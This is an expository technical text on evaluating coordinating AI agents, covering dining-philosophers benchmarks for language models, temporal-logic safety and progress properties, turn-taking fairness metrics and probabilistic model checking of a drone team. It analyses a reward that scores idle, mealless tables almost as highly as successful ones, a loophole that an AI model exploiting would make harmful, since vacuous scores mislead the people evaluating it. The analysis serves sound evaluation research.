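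The experiment covered seven model conditions with 5, 10 and 15 philosophers, with 30 episodes of each combination, or 630 in total. The conditions were four closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7, two open-weight models, Mistral-Small 24B and Qwen3-14B, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B. Newer models have since succeeded all of them, so the results are better evidence about the reward than about what current models can do.

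At the end of an episode the environment computes one reward for the whole table:

R = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance − 0.1 × idling

The first term is 1 if the table avoided deadlock and 0 otherwise. Throughput is the number of meals per turn, and variance measures how unevenly the philosophers shared the meals. The agents never see this formula. Their prompt contains an instruction to eat as many meals as possible and a warning about deadlock.

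With five philosophers, Mistral-Small 24B had a mean reward of 0.827 even though no philosopher ate in any of its 30 episodes. Avoiding deadlock in 25 episodes added 0.833 to the mean, and idling, which averaged 0.062, subtracted 0.006. The other two terms, throughput and variance, were zero because nobody ate.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean reward of 0.866 and a throughput of 0.105, or about 2.6 meals per episode. The other table ate nothing, yet the two rewards differ by less than 5%. Claude's was higher only because it deadlocked less often. Throughput added about 0.053 to its reward, but the variance, which averaged 0.211, subtracted about 0.063. Given the weights, Claude's reward is possible only if it avoided deadlock in at least 27 of the 30 episodes.

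The reason is that a meal takes three turns (two forks, then eating) and each philosopher has only five, so nobody can eat twice. Any episode in which some eat and others don't therefore has a variance of 0.16 or 0.24, while each meal adds only 0.02. For an episode with no deadlock and no idling, the formula gives:

| Philosophers who eat | From throughput | From variance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
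| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | +0.020 | −0.048 | 0.972 |
| 2 | +0.040 | −0.072 | 0.968 |
| 3 | +0.060 | −0.072 | 0.988 |
| 4 | +0.080 | −0.048 | 1.032 |
| 5 | +0.100 | 0 | 1.100 |

The reward is lower when one, two or three philosophers eat than when none do. All five can eat in the time available. If the philosophers act in numerical order, 1 and 3 can eat in the third round, 4 in the fourth, and 2 and 5 in the fifth. That takes close coordination, though, and if a team slowly got better at sharing forks, its reward would fall before it rose.

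A smaller experiment with 270 episodes produced an even clearer case. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B outscored Claude Opus 4.7, with a mean reward of 1.0 in all nine settings, one of which also had five philosophers and five rounds. Its outputs contained no tool calls that the software could read, so its philosophers never touched a fork, and even the idling penalty did not register this. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the result to a fault in the serving setup and draw no conclusion about the model's ability to coordinate.

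The October 2026 revision of the paper warns that high reward does not indicate success, because episodes without meals can also receive it. An earlier version described episodes with a reward near 1 as wins.

### Pairing safety with progress

The paper uses no temporal logic, but its measures translate readily. Let the label deadlock mean that every philosopher holds exactly one fork, eat_i that philosopher i is eating, and hungry_i that philosopher i wants to eat, which in this experiment is true from the start. Four formulas then separate the cases:

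- G ¬deadlock: the table never locks up.
- F(eat_1 ∨ … ∨ eat_5): somebody eats.
- F eat_i, for every i: everybody eats.
- G(hungry_i → F≤k eat_i), for every i: nobody waits more than k steps.

Claude's published mean variance of 0.211 is close to the maximum of 0.24. The mean could not be that high if more than three of the 30 episodes had a variance of zero, so in at least 27 episodes one philosopher ate and another did not.

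| Formula, five philosophers | Mistral-Small 24B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬deadlock | no violation in 25 of 30 episodes | no violation in at least 27 |
| F(eat_1 ∨ … ∨ eat_5) | satisfied in none | satisfied in at least 27 |
| F eat_i, for every i | satisfied in none | satisfied in at most 3 |

The two models look alike in the first row but differ completely in the second. Claude does less well in the third row, because at least one philosopher at its table almost always went unfed.

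If k is shorter than the episode, all of Mistral's episodes and at least 27 of Claude's violate bounded waiting, because at least one philosopher never eats. For any remaining episodes, an evaluator would need the traces to see how long each philosopher waited. The traces would also show whether the philosopher in the same seat went hungry every time, and what Mistral's philosophers were doing. Their idling score was low, so they probably did not spend most of their turns thinking. They may have kept picking up forks and putting them down, or tried to eat without holding both, and the averages would be the same in either case.

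Mistral's 25 episodes without deadlock illustrate a general weakness of safety properties. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness*, a tutorial on specifying concurrent algorithms, that an algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section. (The critical section is the part of a program that only one process may execute at a time, like the corridor in the example of the two robots.) A team that does nothing satisfies every formula of the form "this bad thing never happens" if the bad thing requires some action. An evaluator should therefore pair each such formula with one that requires progress.

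Lamport gives two candidates for the second formula. With the labels used here, the weaker is G((hungry_1 ∨ … ∨ hungry_5) → F(eat_1 ∨ … ∨ eat_5)), which means that whenever somebody is hungry, somebody eats then or later. The stronger is G(hungry_i → F eat_i) for every i, which rules out starvation. The weaker property is usually called "deadlock freedom", a name Lamport finds confusing because the property also excludes livelock, where processes stay busy without making progress. In 25 episodes, Mistral's table was free of deadlock as the reward formula defines it but made no progress in Lamport's sense.

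Neither formula has a deadline, so a monitor needs a bounded version, as it did in the corridor. The formula G F≤k(eat_1 ∨ … ∨ eat_5) requires that, from every step, somebody eats within k steps. A monitor detects a violation k steps after all eating stops, whether the cause is a deadlock, a livelock or a software fault that blocks every tool call. Like bounded waiting, this formula is a safety property, but a team cannot satisfy it by doing nothing. G ¬deadlock is worth keeping alongside it, because a monitor can use it to identify a deadlock as soon as it occurs.

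A progress property is also insufficient by itself. The formula F(eat_1 ∨ … ∨ eat_5) is satisfied permanently once any philosopher eats, even if the table deadlocks on the next turn. The two properties together do not require fairness, because both hold when one philosopher eats every meal.

### Training on the same reward

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also used this reward to fine-tune Qwen3-14B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training ran for 16 steps, each with two groups of three episodes, for a total of 96 episodes.

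With five philosophers, the trained model's throughput was 0.008, compared with 0.020 for the base model, or about 6 meals versus 15 over 30 episodes. The trained model also deadlocked in one more episode (90% compared with 87%). Mean reward was 0.128 before training and 0.092 after. It was also lower after training at the two larger tables, but none of the three decreases was statistically significant.

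The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the reward taught the model not to eat. There was only one training run, it was short, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not try a different reward for comparison. They say they have not shown that the reward's tolerance of zero meals caused the behaviour, or that a revised reward would improve it. The smaller experiment also shows that such comparisons are unstable. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 against 0.09 for its base model in five-round episodes, but 0.17 against 0.24 in fifteen-round ones, with ten episodes in each setting.

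Their conclusion about evaluation is similarly limited. The fault they demonstrate is in this particular reward, which gives a large bonus for avoiding deadlock whether or not anybody eats. Making the bonus conditional on at least one meal would have reduced Mistral's score to slightly below zero. They suggest testing rewards that depend on progress, but whether a single number could express all four formulas is a separate question.

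### Choosing at the same time

In the experiment above, the philosophers act one after another, which makes deadlock easier to avoid. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), an earlier benchmark by the same two researchers, also lets them act at the same time. Each philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release everything or wait. A philosopher who has both forks eats for one step and then releases them automatically. If two philosophers grab the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. An episode lasts at most 30 steps and ends early if every philosopher holds exactly one fork.

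In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers choose without seeing one another's current choices. In sequential mode, they choose one at a time and see the updated state of the forks beside them. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. A later version added two more models and a baseline that acts at random. The table gives the share of five-philosopher episodes that ended in deadlock, with 20 or 30 episodes per entry.

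| Model | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, one round of messages | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | not reported | 0% |

Without messages, all five models deadlocked more often in simultaneous mode than the random baseline did, although the gap for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance. The models fail because they reason alike. In one published transcript with three philosophers, all three see two free forks, decide to follow a consistent order, and take the fork on their right, which locks the table. A consistent order is a classical remedy for deadlock, but the order has to apply to the forks themselves. When every philosopher starts from the same side, they create the circular wait that the remedy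 is supposed to prevent.

This also explains why smaller tables deadlocked more often. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes with three philosophers, while Gemini's rate fell from 90% with five philosophers to 10% with ten. If each philosopher picked a side by tossing a coin, the chance of all picking the same side on the first move would be 25% for three philosophers, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. In STAT, larger teams had more conflicts because they competed for the same number of tasks, but here each extra philosopher brings another fork, and a deadlock requires every philosopher to be stuck.

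Letting agents send messages did not reliably reduce deadlock, which became more frequent for three models and slightly less frequent for two. Messages reach the sender's neighbours one step late, after the sender has already acted, and in the first version of the paper agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. The clearest change was in GPT-5.2, whose deadlocks rose from 5 episodes out of 20 to 13, while its throughput barely changed, from 0.446 meals per step to 0.452. Throughput is the number of meals in an episode divided by the number of steps the episode lasted. Because a deadlock ends the episode, throughput doesn't account for the meals lost afterwards.

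Claude's 60% in sequential mode has a different explanation. In the episodes that ran out of time, the philosophers mostly alternated between waiting and trying to take forks that were not free. The circular wait never arose, but the benchmark also counts a long period without progress as a deadlock. Those episodes would satisfy G ¬deadlock under the strict label used above but violate the bounded progress formula. The table combines these two properties in one column, but an evaluator who wanted to fix the problem would need to know which one had failed.

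### Two remedies and their side effects

The later version of *DPBench* tests several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. Two are prompt instructions named after classical solutions. Resource ordering traditionally means numbering the forks and always taking the lower-numbered one first, but here the prompt tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Symmetry breaking often means choosing at random, but here the prompt advises philosophers to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork. Another remedy gives the philosophers three rounds of discussion before each action.

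| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five philosophers, simultaneous | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.146 | 0.830 |
| Minimal prompt, rules but no goal | 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Symmetry breaking | 0% | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| Resource ordering | 0% | 0.733 | 0.409 |
| Three rounds of discussion | 0% | 0.557 | 0.692 |

No deadlock occurred in 20 episodes with each of the three remedies, although the true rate could still be as high as about 16%. Resource ordering can also be proved to prevent deadlock if every philosopher obeys the rule. When every philosopher holds exactly one fork, they must all be holding the fork on the same side. Under the rule, an even-numbered philosopher with one fork holds the right one and an odd-numbered philosopher holds the left one, so this state cannot arise. The first version of Hasan and BusiReddyGari's paper presented deadlock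 as a weakness of language models, but the later version attributes it to the protocol around them because a single paragraph of instructions was enough to remove it.

The fairness column is harder to interpret. It is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and 1 means that all philosophers ate equally often. The minimal prompt scores 1 because nobody ate, so it satisfies the measure vacuously, much as Mistral's idle philosophers satisfied the requirement to avoid deadlock.

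Resource ordering has the lowest fairness and the highest throughput in the table. Neither figure varies across its 20 episodes, so a reader can reconstruct what happened by following the rules by hand. Suppose the philosophers are numbered 0 to 4, and each one's right fork is the next one's left fork. Philosophers 0 and 1 both want the fork between them first, and 0 gets it because the lower number wins. Philosopher 2 beats 3 in the same way, and philosopher 4 has no rival for its first fork on the opening step. Philosophers 2 and 4 eat at step 3, and 0 eats at step 5.

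The pattern then repeats. Philosopher 2 eats every three steps, and philosophers 0 and 4 eat every five. Whenever the first fork that 1 or 3 needs becomes free, the lower-numbered neighbour also tries to take it and gets it again. After 30 steps, philosophers 0 to 4 have eaten 6, 0, 10, 0 and 6 meals. The total is 22 meals, or 0.733 per step, and the fairness formula gives 0.409. These figures match the published values exactly.

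So the remedy with the best throughput and no deadlocks probably starved two of the five philosophers in every episode. This is a version of the flaw Dijkstra pointed out, but here a single neighbour and a tie-breaking rule are enough to starve a philosopher. The table satisfies G ¬deadlock and, until the last few steps of the episode, G F≤2(eat_0 ∨ … ∨ eat_4), since somebody eats at least once in every three steps. F eat_1 and F eat_3 are still unsatisfied at step 30, and would remain so however long the episode lasted if the philosophers kept to the same rule.

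## Turn-taking among agents that share one resource

Philosophers 1 and 3 probably never ate under resource ordering, which most people would call unfair. But researchers use "fairness" in at least four senses, and a team can satisfy one while badly failing another.

### Four meanings of fairness

In program verification, fairness is usually an assumption about the scheduler, the mechanism that decides which process acts next. Let enabled_i mean that agent i could take a certain action at this step, and taken_i that it does take it. Two versions are standard:

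- Weak fairness, F G enabled_i → G F taken_i: if the action is possible at every step from some point on, the agent takes it infinitely often.
- Strong fairness, G F enabled_i → G F taken_i: if the action is possible infinitely often, the agent takes it infinitely often.

Philosopher 1's first fork was repeatedly free but never stayed free. If the meal went on forever like this, weak fairness would hold vacuously and strong fairness would fail. Engineers assume one of these formulas to rule out runs in which the scheduler ignores a process forever, then use it to prove that every request gets an answer. Neither formula has a deadline, so no finite trace can refute either one.

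The Gini coefficient and the meal-count variance in the philosophers' reward measure only how equal the agents' totals are. Turn-taking also requires access to be spread evenly over time. Policy P4 in the corridor, where A crosses six times and then B crosses six times, gives equal totals but fails this requirement.

Equal treatment of groups comes from research on automated decisions about people, such as loans and bail. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, give the usual definitions. Demographic parity requires

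|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε,

where A = 1 is a favourable decision and G is the person's group. Equalized odds applies to predictions, and requires both the false positive rates and the true positive rates of the two groups to differ by at most ε. Like properties that compare several runs, these need more than one case to check, and the order of the cases is irrelevant. The operator of a mixed fleet could use demographic parity to check whether robots from two manufacturers get the corridor equally often when they ask for it.

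### The Honey-Jar Game

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, study turn-taking in a repeated race called the Honey-Jar Game. Each of n agents starts two moves away from a jar. At each time step, all agents simultaneously choose whether to move or stay, and the race ends when at least one arrives. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all arrive together, each earns 100/n (or 100/n² in a second version), and if all arrive together, nobody earns anything. The group therefore earns most when every race has a sole winner, and it can share these wins evenly by taking turns. Each whole race is treated as one step of the trace.

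The agents learn independently by Q-learning, each with its own table of expected future rewards, and cannot communicate. In one version they see only every agent's position, and in another they also see which one, if any, was the sole winner of the previous race. The groups have 2, 3, 5, 8 or 10 agents, and training lasts from 1,000 races for two agents to 385,281 for ten.

The choice between the two versions matters because every race starts from the same positions. Agents that see only positions and follow fixed, deterministic policies will therefore repeat the same race forever. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that both versions allow a round-robin policy, but a fixed, deterministic one requires memory of the last winner. With that memory, agents can take turns if each moves only when the one before it in the order has just won.

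For comparison, random agents move or stay with equal probability. Such an agent arrives at step t with probability (t − 1)/2^t. The chance that a race has a sole winner is therefore 81% for two agents, 48% for five and 19% for ten.

### Scoring the order of wins

The ideal is perfect alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive races. To measure how close a group comes, the alternation metrics slide a window of n races along the sequence, score each window between 0 and 1, and average the scores. There are six variants. The main one, CALT, gives a window the score

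(f/τ)² × Σ(n − Y) / (n(n − 1)).

Here f is the number of different agents that reach the jar during the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, Y is the number of arrivals in one race, and the sum runs over the n races. The first factor falls when the same agent keeps arriving, and the second falls when agents arrive together. A stricter variant, AALT, divides the number of agents that win alone exactly once by τ.

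Two agents could produce the winning sequences ABAB or AABB. The windows of AABB are AA, AB and BB. In AA and BB, one agent accounts for both arrivals, so f/τ is 1/2 and each window scores 1/4. AB scores 1, which gives a mean of 0.5. Every window of ABAB scores 1.

Computing these windows is slow for large groups, so Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop a measure that is faster to compute, Rotational Periodicity. It gives each agent two scores. The first compares the agent's mean wait between sole wins, including the waits at the start and end of the run, with the ideal wait of n − 1, by dividing the smaller of the two by the larger. The second measures how close the agent's number of sole wins is to a fair share. Rotational Periodicity is the average of the two scores over all agents.

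| | ABAB | AABB |
|---|---|---|
| Sole wins, A and B | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| CALT | 1 | 0.5 |
| AALT | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rotational Periodicity | 1 | 1 |
| Longest wait, in races | 1 | 2 |

Rotational Periodicity gives both sequences a perfect score. In AABB, A waits 0 races between its wins and 2 races after them, so its mean wait is 1, which is the ideal. In a sequence of any length, an agent's waits add up to the number of races it does not win, so their mean depends almost entirely on how often the agent wins rather than when. P4 also scores 1.

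In practice, Rotational Periodicity measures whether agents have equal totals of sole wins. Papadopoulos and colleagues use ABBAABBA, which scores 0.89, to show that the measure detects an irregular rhythm. But the missing 0.11 comes from how the waits fall at the two ends of the run, and it shrinks towards zero if the pattern continues.

It still ranked 30 sets of results almost exactly as CALT did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, probably because those groups differed mainly in how often any agent won alone. In the runs with ten agents, it took 0.67 seconds to compute, compared with about 13 for an alternation metric. The longest wait would take about as little time to compute, and it does distinguish the two sequences.

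### Learners that take turns worse than chance

The table compares the learners with random agents. Reward fairness is the lowest total reward among the agents divided by the highest. Efficiency is the group's average reward per race as a share of the maximum of 100. The learners see only positions, except in the column marked "with memory".

| Agents | Reward fairness, learners / random | Efficiency, learners / random | CALT, learners | CALT, learners with memory | CALT, random |
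|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 / 0.972 | 0.666 / 0.818 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.921 / 0.972 | 0.517 / 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.963 / 0.954 | 0.457 / 0.727 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.993 / 0.893 | 0.402 / 0.526 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.989 / 0.913 | 0.409 / 0.443 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

(The second of the two papers defines reward fairness as the mean reward divided by the highest. That ratio can't fall below 0.5 for two agents, so the 0.490 must come from the definition used here.)

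With eight agents, the learners' rewards are more equal than those of random agents, but their CALT is a sixth as high. Memory of the last winner helps the larger groups, but even the learners that could have taken turns score well below chance. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, did no better in a test with three agents that saw only positions. Two agents acting at random reach a CALT of 0.486, which might pass for moderately good coordination without the random baseline.

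Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics hide the failure. This is true of reward fairness for three or more agents, but efficiency is lower for the learners in every row, and the gap is large with three agents. Average reward was therefore enough to detect a problem but not to identify it.

The published scores suggest that the main problem was collisions. Together, they imply that only 1.4% to 2.8% of races among the ten agents without memory had a sole winner, compared with 19% for random agents. Most of the reward came from ties, which keep reward fairness high because each tied agent receives the same amount. The group failed at avoiding conflicts as much as at taking turns, and a low CALT alone doesn't distinguish between these failures.

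CALT rose early in training, while the agents still acted mostly at random, then fell as they began to follow what they had learned. One likely reason is that giving way brings an agent no reward until its own turn comes, up to n − 1 races later. All the experiments use one set of learning parameters and one family of games. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the results as a documented failure case, not a general limit on Q-learning.

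### Turn-taking as a formula

Neither paper uses temporal logic, but bounded waiting expresses perfect alternation exactly. Let win_i mean that agent i is the sole winner of a race. All agents always want the honey, so the formula needs no label for requests:

G F≤n−1 win_i, for every agent i.

This requires each agent to win at least once in any n consecutive races. There are n agents and each race has at most one sole winner, so each must win exactly once. As in the corridor, the evaluator should not count a violation when the deadline falls after the run ends.

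On AABB, a monitor reports a violation for B at race 2 and for A at race 4, so an engineer can go straight to those races and look at what the agents saw and did. The CALT of 0.5 doesn't show where the violations occurred, although the individual window scores would show this roughly. Adding the conflict formula G ¬(arrive_i ∧ arrive_k) for each pair of agents would show whether an agent waited because another kept winning or because the group kept colliding.

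If a general bound k replaces n − 1, the smallest k that a run satisfies is the longest wait of any agent. For example, the smallest k is 2 for a run that repeats AABB forever.

A metric is better than a formula for comparing imperfect policies. Each of two random agents wins alone in about 41% of races, so over 10,000 races each will probably go about 16 races in a row without a sole win at some point. Both the random agents and the learners would almost certainly fail a formula with k = 5, while CALT gives 0.486 for one pair and 0.315 or 0.322 for the other. CALT also gives partial credit to a group in which most members rotate properly and one never wins. The formula for the excluded agent fails, as it should if exclusion is unacceptable, but the verdict on the whole group is then the same as for a group that never takes turns.

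### Limits on shares and rates

No LTL formula can express the requirement that A wins at most half of all races in a run of any length, even though this requirement looks simpler than turn-taking.

Every LTL formula has a monitor with a finite number of states. If the monitor reads one run in which A wins once, another in which A wins twice, and so on, two of these runs must leave it in the same state once there are more runs than states. Suppose they are the runs with 3 and 5 wins. If B then wins three races in a row, A has won 3 races out of 6 in the first run, which is allowed, and 5 out of 8 in the second, which is not. The monitor was in the same state before those three races, so it must give both runs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

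An agent's share of wins over a whole run is difficult to check because the count has no limit. The monitor needs a counter, which the percentage quantifiers of Medhat and colleagues add to the logic. A requirement that A never lead B by more than three wins needs only a few states, because the monitor can stop counting once the lead is too large. A limit on the share over the last ten races is also possible without a counter, though the formula would be long.

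A counter gives A's share so far exactly. An evaluator often wants to know something else, namely how likely the policy is to let A win in general. *Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), describes monitors that estimate such a probability from one growing sequence. In the simplest case, the probability is the same in every race and the races are independent. The monitor keeps the running share R and outputs the interval R ± ε, with

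ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2t)),

where t is the number of races so far and δ is the accepted chance of error. If A has won 60 of 100 races and δ is 0.05, ε is 0.136 and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74. An equal chance of 0.5 is still plausible. If A has won 600 of 1,000, the interval is 0.56 to 0.64, which rules it out.

This guarantee covers only a single check, made after a number of races fixed in advance. A monitor that checks after every race can be wrong each time, and over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Cano and colleagues therefore also give a wider interval that has probability 1 − δ of being correct at every check in the run. For the same data, its ε is 0.28 after 100 races and 0.094 after 1,000. The interval after 1,000 races is then 0.51 to 0.69, which is barely enough for the monitor to report an imbalance.

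Both intervals can mislead when the races depend on one another. Cano and colleagues give the example of a process that rarely switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. The long-run share of heads is one half, but after a long stretch with one coin, the simple monitor reports a bias with high confidence. A version of P4 with blocks of 1,000 crossings would cause the same error. After the first block, even the wider interval would put A's chance above 0.90.

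A more conservative monitor exists for processes of this kind, but it requires an upper bound τ on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state affects the process. For a simple share, its interval for a single check is 3√τ times as wide as the first interval above. With τ = 100, it is 30 times as wide, so the monitor needs 900 times as many races to reach the same precision. Without any assumptions about the process, no monitor can estimate the long-run share, because the process could change its behaviour after the last observation.

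Monitoring how groups are treated raises the same problem of getting many samples from one run. Baumeister and colleagues divide the stream of events into trials that they can treat as independent. In their example of a tool that predicts reoffending, a trial consists of one defendant's risk score and any later offence. The monitor estimates conditional probabilities from the outcome counts for each group. It is written in RTLola, a language for computing with streams of timed data, so it can also require the later event to happen by a deadline.

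### Searching for unequal episodes

A trained team may share rewards evenly in most episodes and very unevenly in a few. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for these few. They measure equality with Jain's index,

(Σx_i)² / (N · Σx_i²),

where x_i is agent i's total reward in the episode and N is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all totals are equal and 1/N when one agent gets everything. An episode counts as a fairness failure if its index is at or below a threshold, which is 0.80 for a navigation task and a pursuit task and 0.67 for a foraging task. With three agents, 0.67 is the value when two share the reward equally and the third gets nothing.

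FairTest is a genetic search, like the one Gross and colleagues used to find coordination failures. It starts from random episodes and favours those with a low index, a high probability of unfairness according to a classifier trained on earlier episodes, and decisions in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions. It creates candidates by splicing two episodes together at a point where the team was in a similar situation, or by shifting the agents' positions and speeds partway through an episode and letting the policy continue from there. It then filters the candidates using the classifier and the agents' indifference. The classifier's prediction alone never counts as a failure, because the index must come from an episode the team has actually played.

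Wang and Xie tested teams trained with IQL and QMIX on the three tasks, with ten runs for each combination. FairTest found more failures than any of the four competing methods in every case, and on average 221% more than the best of them. In the pursuit task with IQL, it found 4,523 unfair episodes per run, compared with 883 for random testing. Most of the gain came from the filter. Without it, the search found only 1,046.

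FairTest may have run more episodes than the methods it was compared with. Each method had a budget of 18,000 episodes, but FairTest reported 20,592 failures per run in the foraging task with IQL. The budget seems to leave out the 22,500 random episodes from which the search selects its starting populations, which would bring the total to 40,500. Random testing at its measured rate would find about 2,000 failures in that many pursuit episodes, fewer than half as many as FairTest found. In the navigation task, however, FairTest's lead over the strongest competitor could disappear.

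In the pursuit task, Jain's index can also be lower for an episode in which every predator does better. Each of the three predators loses reward in proportion to its distance from the prey. If all three lose 100 points, the index is a perfect 1. If they lose 10, 10 and 60, the index is 0.56 and the episode counts as a failure.

The index depends only on each agent's total for the episode, so FairTest would not find a team that behaves like P4. If the search used the longest wait instead of the index, it would look for the starting positions and disturbances that make some agent wait longest for its turn.

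## Eighteen properties of a drone team that learned to communicate

Every result so far comes from recorded runs. Model checking would cover all possible runs, but it requires a model of the system, and a team of neural networks doesn't come with one. One solution is to replace each network with a simpler set of rules that imitates it and that a model checker can process.

In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained agents to exchange very short messages, each a single entry from a small learned codebook. In a second paper, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, they tried this replacement on a team of drones that communicates in a similar way. They calculated how likely the team was to satisfy each of 18 temporal properties.

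### The task and its reward

Five drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right. It can detect a target only within a distance of 2 but can exchange messages with drones up to 8 away. Each message is one of 128 codes, and the drones learn during training what to use them for.

The team earns 10 points per target and another 100 for capturing all three. It loses 1 point per collision and 0.01 per step. The published task success rate is 73.8%.

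A fully successful episode scores about 130 points, so a collision has little effect on the average return. If one episode in a hundred contains a collision, the average falls by 0.01, the same as if every episode lasted one step longer.

### Properties with a probability

The formula G ¬collision is true or false of a single run. For a team that starts from random positions, "never" is usually too strict, because a collision will happen in some run sooner or later. The researchers therefore use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts a limit on how often a formula may fail:

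P≤0.01[F collision]

*The P operator*, a page in the manual of the model checker PRISM, explains the notation. The property holds if the probability that a run satisfies the formula in brackets meets the bound, so here at most 1% of runs may contain a collision. P≥0.99[G ¬collision] means the same thing. If P=? replaces the bound, PRISM returns the probability itself.

No single run can confirm or refute such a property. PCTL can also limit the number of violations within a run. PRISM's *Property specification* includes the example P<0.1[F≤100 num_errors > 5], which means the probability of more than five errors in the first 100 time units is below 10%.

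If a model has several initial states, PRISM treats a bound as met only when it holds from all of them. The drone study averages over random starting positions, which is a weaker requirement. Suppose that one start in twenty led to a collision 6% of the time and the others never did. The average would be 0.3%, well within the limit, even though the collision rate from the bad starts would be six times the limit.

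The number of episodes also matters. If 0.3% of episodes had a collision, a fleet that flew 100 missions a day would have such an episode about every three days.

### From networks to a model

The first step is distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complex one. Here the simple model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the drone's situation that ends in an action. *MAVIPER* introduced the first algorithms for extracting such trees from teams of neural networks.

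A tree that used only the drone's raw observations chose the same action as the network 78.2% of the time. Adding features that describe the positions of other drones and targets, the messages and the state of the task raised the agreement to 97.9%. The resulting trees are up to 15 questions deep and have between 1,800 and 4,200 nodes, so they are hard to check by reading.

The second step translates the trees into PRISM's input language, where a collision between drones 1 and 2 is written as (x1 = x2) & (y1 = y2), meaning that both are in the same cell. If the drones move simultaneously, this formula would not count a collision between two neighbouring drones that swap cells, because they would fly through each other without ever being in the same cell.

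A model of all five drones would be too large, so the third step is to check them two at a time. The model for each pair has about 160,000 reachable states. It represents the other three drones only by frequencies measured in recorded episodes, such as how often a neighbour behaves in a certain way in a given situation.

The last step combines the pairs using the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

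P(some pair collides) ≤ sum of P(i and k collide) over all pairs i, k.

This is true whether or not the events are independent. Five drones form 10 pairs, so a total of 0.3% is an average of 0.03% per pair. If the risk per pair stayed the same, the bound would be 0.63% for seven drones (21 pairs) and 1.35% for ten drones (45 pairs), which is over the limit. The largest team that could pass at that risk is eight. The risk per pair would probably also rise in a more crowded grid.

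An upper bound of 1.35% would mean that this method could no longer show that ten drones meet the limit, but it would not prove that they break it.

The union bound suits requirements that a pair of drones can violate, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a minimum distance. It is less suitable for the requirement to capture every target, because failure there can depend on all five drones and doesn't break down into failures by pairs. The method therefore supports the safety results better than the teamwork results.

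### Sixteen of eighteen

The 18 properties cover safety (S), liveness (L) and cooperation (C). The researchers evaluate all of them over 200 steps, so the liveness properties are bounded. The table gives a selection, and its last column comes from simulations of the original networks.

| Property | Formula | Required | Decision trees | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
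| S2 | F boundary_violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| S3 | G separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| S4 | F deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not given |
| S5 | G connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | not given |
| L1 | F captured ≥ 1 | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| L3 | F captured ≥ 3 | at least 70% | met, no figure given | not given |
| L4 | F≤200 all_captured | at least 50% | 43.8%, missed | 48.2% |
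| C5 | F coord_capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| C6 | F role_differentiation | at least 75% | 68.8%, missed | not given |

The team meets 16 of the 18 thresholds, including all five for safety. It misses L4 (full capture within 200 steps) and C6 (role differentiation). C6 requires that, at some step, the drone farthest from its target be more than twice as far away as the nearest one.

The total of 16 is slightly inflated. Any policy satisfies L6, which requires every episode to end, because the simulator stops at step 200. C3, which concerns whether the team learns of a discovery, is almost trivial as printed, because a single step without a discovery satisfies it.

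A bigger problem is that the results for L3 and L4 can't both be right as printed. There are three targets, so "at least three captured" and "all captured" are the same event, and both properties cover the same 200 steps. Yet L3 supposedly has a probability of at least 70%, while L4 has 43.8%. If 43.8% is correct, L3 fails as well and the total drops to 15.

The task success rate of 73.8% makes this more puzzling. Under the reward, a mission succeeds when the team captures all targets. The rate would fit L3, but it doesn't fit L4 for either the trees or the original networks, which captured all targets in 48.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes. That gap of more than 25 percentage points is too large to be sampling error.

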